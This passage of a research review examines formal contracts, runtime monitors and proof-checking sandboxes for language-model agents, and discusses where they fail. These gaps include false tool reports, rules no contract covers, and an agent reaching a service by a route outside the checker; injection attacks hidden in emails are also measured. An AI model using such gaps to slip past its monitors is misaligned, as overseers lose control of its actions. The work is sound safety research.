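A car that keeps 45 metres obeys the rule and can still crash in the last three cases. If the car in front braked harder than anyone could reasonably expect, the car behind is not to blame under the rules, but that doesn't make its passengers safer. Jackson and Zave weakened the zoo's other requirement in a similar way. The zoo wanted everyone who had paid to be able to enter, but other visitors or a police cordon might block them, so the requirement became only that the machine must not prevent them from entering.

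IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that such a safety model must consider, including how hard the car in front may brake, but it doesn't set the numbers. The list makes the assumptions explicit and comparable between manufacturers, but someone still has to choose B and find out how often real drivers exceed it.

Critics, including the safety engineer Philip Koopman, have pointed out that slopes, bends and road surfaces also affect braking and can change while a car is braking. A designer can allow for the worst case, but then the car has to stay so far back that other drivers will keep moving into the gap. In some situations, no distance is enough to guarantee safety.

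### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying this kind of reasoning to advanced AI, an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a specified harm.

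The usual objection is to the first part. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs about AI in the physical world can at best cover a rough approximation of its behavior over short periods. Smith had made the point before the proposal, arguing in 1985 that a proof relates a system to a model but never relates the model to the world.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) accepts Smith's point but still develops the framework for agents that act through software tools. If a contract limits an agent's spending, for example, the model has to cover only what can change the amount spent. The model can also leave out the agent's reasoning, because the agent can act only through a program that checks each action.

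Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They prefer yes-or-no guarantees where these are achievable, but consider them the wrong target for a whole system built on a language model, because the model may respond differently to the same instruction, sensors are noisy, and the environment keeps changing.

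The first reason doesn't count against a checking program that blocks every unproved action, because the program works the same way however erratic the agent is. The second reason still applies, because the program depends on a hotel, a bank or a sensor behaving as the model allows. The original proposal also permits probabilities, so the two camps disagree less here than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

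There is still dispute over how much of the world a useful guarantee has to cover. Guaranteeing that an agent never spends more than €2,000 requires a model of one payment service, but guaranteeing that it never helps anyone cause serious harm would require a model of what other people do with its work. Neither of the 2026 papers offers such a model.

### Checking assumptions while an agent runs

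If nobody can prove an assumption in advance, a monitor can at least check it during use. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, do this for language-model agents that call tools. An operator writes an assumption and a guarantee in temporal logic for finite traces. In one example, the guarantee allows a refund only after approval and only up to $42, so the monitor blocks a proposed refund of $50 even if someone has approved it. An operator could add the assumption that the company's policy service supplies valid authorization data.

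The monitor tracks both parts and gives separate verdicts:

| What the monitor has established | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The assumption has failed for good | The contract no longer applies, and the environment is at fault |
| The guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption has not | The agent is at fault |
| Neither | The contract is still active |

A duty without a deadline, such as confirming every refund, can stay open throughout the session. The monitor gives its final verdict on such a duty when the session ends.

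Both verdicts depend on classifying each observation as decided by either the agent or the environment. Xiao and colleagues assign tool results to the environment, but an agent that sends the policy service a garbled query may get invalid data back. A review of the recorded session would then attribute the failure to the environment even though the agent caused it, as in the parked courier example. During live use, the monitor can withhold a result that breaks an assumption, but it can't undo what the tool has already done.

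On a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields, the unmonitored agent avoided 32% of the forbidden tasks. With the monitor it avoided 98%, and its success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. The same contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe sessions in recordings of 23 models. When Xiao and colleagues gave the monitor perfect information on the most influential observation, whether the requested action had succeeded, that figure rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the missed sessions therefore broke rules that no contract covered.

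In a test of attacks hidden in emails and search results, the monitor reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. It took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A company would have to supply that information itself and might get it wrong.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines monitoring with a proof made beforehand. The agent first writes a plan, and the verifier Dafny checks it against the company's policy. For example, Dafny rejects a plan that cancels a flight reservation without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. The proof assumes that each tool satisfies its contract, such as that a payment tool returns a confirmation number when given a positive amount and a valid card.

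He and colleagues also have the verifier check that every step of the plan is reachable. This guards against a vacuous pass caused by tool contracts that contradict one another.

During the run, a monitor checks each tool's result against the tool's contract and stops the run if the result violates it, because the proof can no longer be trusted. Few of the approaches in this report are as strict about a broken assumption. However, the monitor checks only what the tool returns, and only after the tool has acted. If a payment tool returns a confirmation number without making the payment, the result still satisfies the contract.

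On 207 tasks with four language models, the agents built by He and colleagues never violated a specification, while the best earlier method complied in at most 93% of cases. The monitor blocks calls that would break the same specifications, so the perfect score is less informative than it looks. The more useful finding is that the agents' task completion rate was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher, because the plan gave them an alternative when the monitor blocked a call.

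### Contracts that weaken gradually

Bensalem and colleagues want the guarantee to hold even when the assumption is slightly violated. They describe a care robot that a caregiver sends to Rooms 12, 15 and 18 to check on residents and bring water. One layer of software checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. A second checks whether the robot may act under current conditions, and cancels the visit to Room 15 because of a medical procedure there. A third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

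The probability that all three layers work is

Pr(safe) = Pr(first) × Pr(second, given first) × Pr(third, given both)

With values of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, the result is about 0.94. If we know only how often each layer works on its own, we can add the three probabilities and subtract 2 to get a lower bound. When failures coincide, the probability of a safe run is higher than this bound, because a run in which two layers fail is still only one unsafe run.

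The paper includes a formula meant to improve the lower bound by adding, for each pair of layers, the probability that both fail. This can give too high a figure. Suppose all three layers depend on one language model and fail in the same 10% of runs. The system is safe in 90% of runs, but the formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1. The formula must also subtract the probability that all three fail together. Bensalem and colleagues themselves warn that a shared language model could make several layers fail at once.

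They propose that if the environment departs slightly from the assumption, the guarantee should weaken at most in proportion. For example, if people take 70 minutes to open the door instead of the assumed 60, the courier robot may deliver the parcel 10 or 20 minutes late but must not abandon it.

This works for the courier because we can measure lateness in minutes. A contract for a language-model agent would also need a way to measure how far apart two instructions are. "Enter Room 15" and "Enter Room 16" differ by one character but send the robot to different residents, while two very different sentences may ask for the same thing. Bensalem and colleagues say no suitable measure exists yet. They also accept that some breaches, such as the robot leaving the area where its makers certified it to operate, are too serious for a gradual response.

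The probabilities are hard to estimate as well. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so engineers can't treat the steps as independent trials. They also have to redo the estimates if the operator replaces the language model.

### Proofs attached to each action

Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof for every action. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip for at most €2,000. The agency's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the family's passport and the agency's fee. To call a tool, the agent must submit a proof that the call will respect the contract. The Airlock itself works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and only then makes the call.

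Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with input i from state s can lead to state s′, and let C be the contract's conditions. The agent has to prove

∃s′ D(i, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

for every state s that fits what it can see. The right half means that every possible outcome respects the contract. The left half means that the model allows at least one outcome, and its purpose is to prevent vacuous passes. Suppose the model of a payment tool covers only payments up to €1,000. It then lists no outcomes for a payment of €5,000, so the right half is true and would permit the payment. The left half is false, so the Airlock refuses.

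The main theorem is that the family's protections hold at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one, if seven conditions are met:

| Condition | How it could fail in the travel example |
|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | It accepts a false proof |
| The tools' models cover everything that can happen | A booking adds a fee that the model doesn't allow for |
| The contract starts correctly, and the Airlock keeps it intact between calls | A deadline passes while the agent is thinking |
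| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the amount after the Airlock has checked the proof |
| The records stay true of the world (fidelity) | The ledger shows €1,900, but the hotel has charged €2,100 |
| The contract's conditions are enough for safety (adequacy) | They leave out taxi fares, which the family also wanted to limit |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock (isolation) | It reaches the booking site by another route |

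The second condition is the inclusion required for an over-approximation, applied to each tool. Fidelity and adequacy together connect the machine's records to the world, as W does for the turnstile. Fidelity depends on what a record means. If the hotel cancels on Tuesday, "the hotel confirmed the booking on Monday" stays true, but "the room is booked" becomes false.

None of the seven conditions concerns the agent's honesty or intelligence, so a new agent doesn't require a new argument. But if each condition held with probability 0.99, the theorem would support its conclusion with a probability of only about 0.93 without further information.

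Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording how the parties handle each condition, whether by proving it from simpler conditions, making someone responsible for it, reducing the risk through testing or monitoring, or accepting the risk. Only proof and testing give reason to believe that the condition holds. If the hotel agrees to pay for its mistakes, the family knows whom to ask for compensation and the hotel has a reason to be careful, but the ledger may still be wrong.

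Even if all seven conditions are met, the contract may not express what the family wanted. It might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a language model could search for such cases and show them to both parties before they sign.

The four approaches differ in how much they leave to trust:

| Work | Proved | Tested | Taken on trust |
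|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | For safety guarantees, live checks and later review agree if the assumption held | The monitor, on four benchmarks | Accurate reports of events, and contracts that cover the right rules |
| He and colleagues | A fully verified plan follows the policy if the tools keep their contracts | 207 tasks, and each tool's reported result | The hand-checked policies and contracts, and honest reports from tools |
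| Bensalem and colleagues | How the layers' probabilities combine, apart from the faulty bound | Nothing yet, as the figures are illustrative | The estimates for each layer |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | The protections hold for any agent under the seven conditions | No trial in practical use yet | Whatever the parties haven't proved about services, computers and their own intentions |

### What would settle the disagreement

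If someone has proved "A implies G" and G fails in use, then either A failed or something the proof took for granted did. Operators could therefore list the assumptions in A and check, each time a deployed agent fails, whether any of them was false. If most failures involve a false assumption from the list, supporters are right that the proof directs attention to the right places, and if most don't, the sceptics are right that the list leaves out what matters. Operators would have to publish the list beforehand, because after a failure it is easy to name the missing assumption.

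The separate verdicts in Xiao and colleagues' monitor would let an operator count how often each assumption fails. But a monitor won't detect failures if the reports it receives are false, so a second team would also need to check the outcomes independently, for instance by comparing the payment ledger with bank statements.

A fair trial would also include similar agents without proofs, doing the same work in the same places. Otherwise, a low failure rate might only mean that the work was easy. The trial should also count unfinished tasks, since an agent that does nothing can satisfy most safety contracts.

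Such evidence will be slow to collect for demanding guarantees. To show with 95% confidence that an assumption holds at least 99.9% of the time, an operator needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the assumption covers a whole day, each trial takes a day, and one robot would need more than eight years. Three hundred robots could finish in ten days, but their trials would not be independent if they all relied on the same payment service, because one outage would affect them all.
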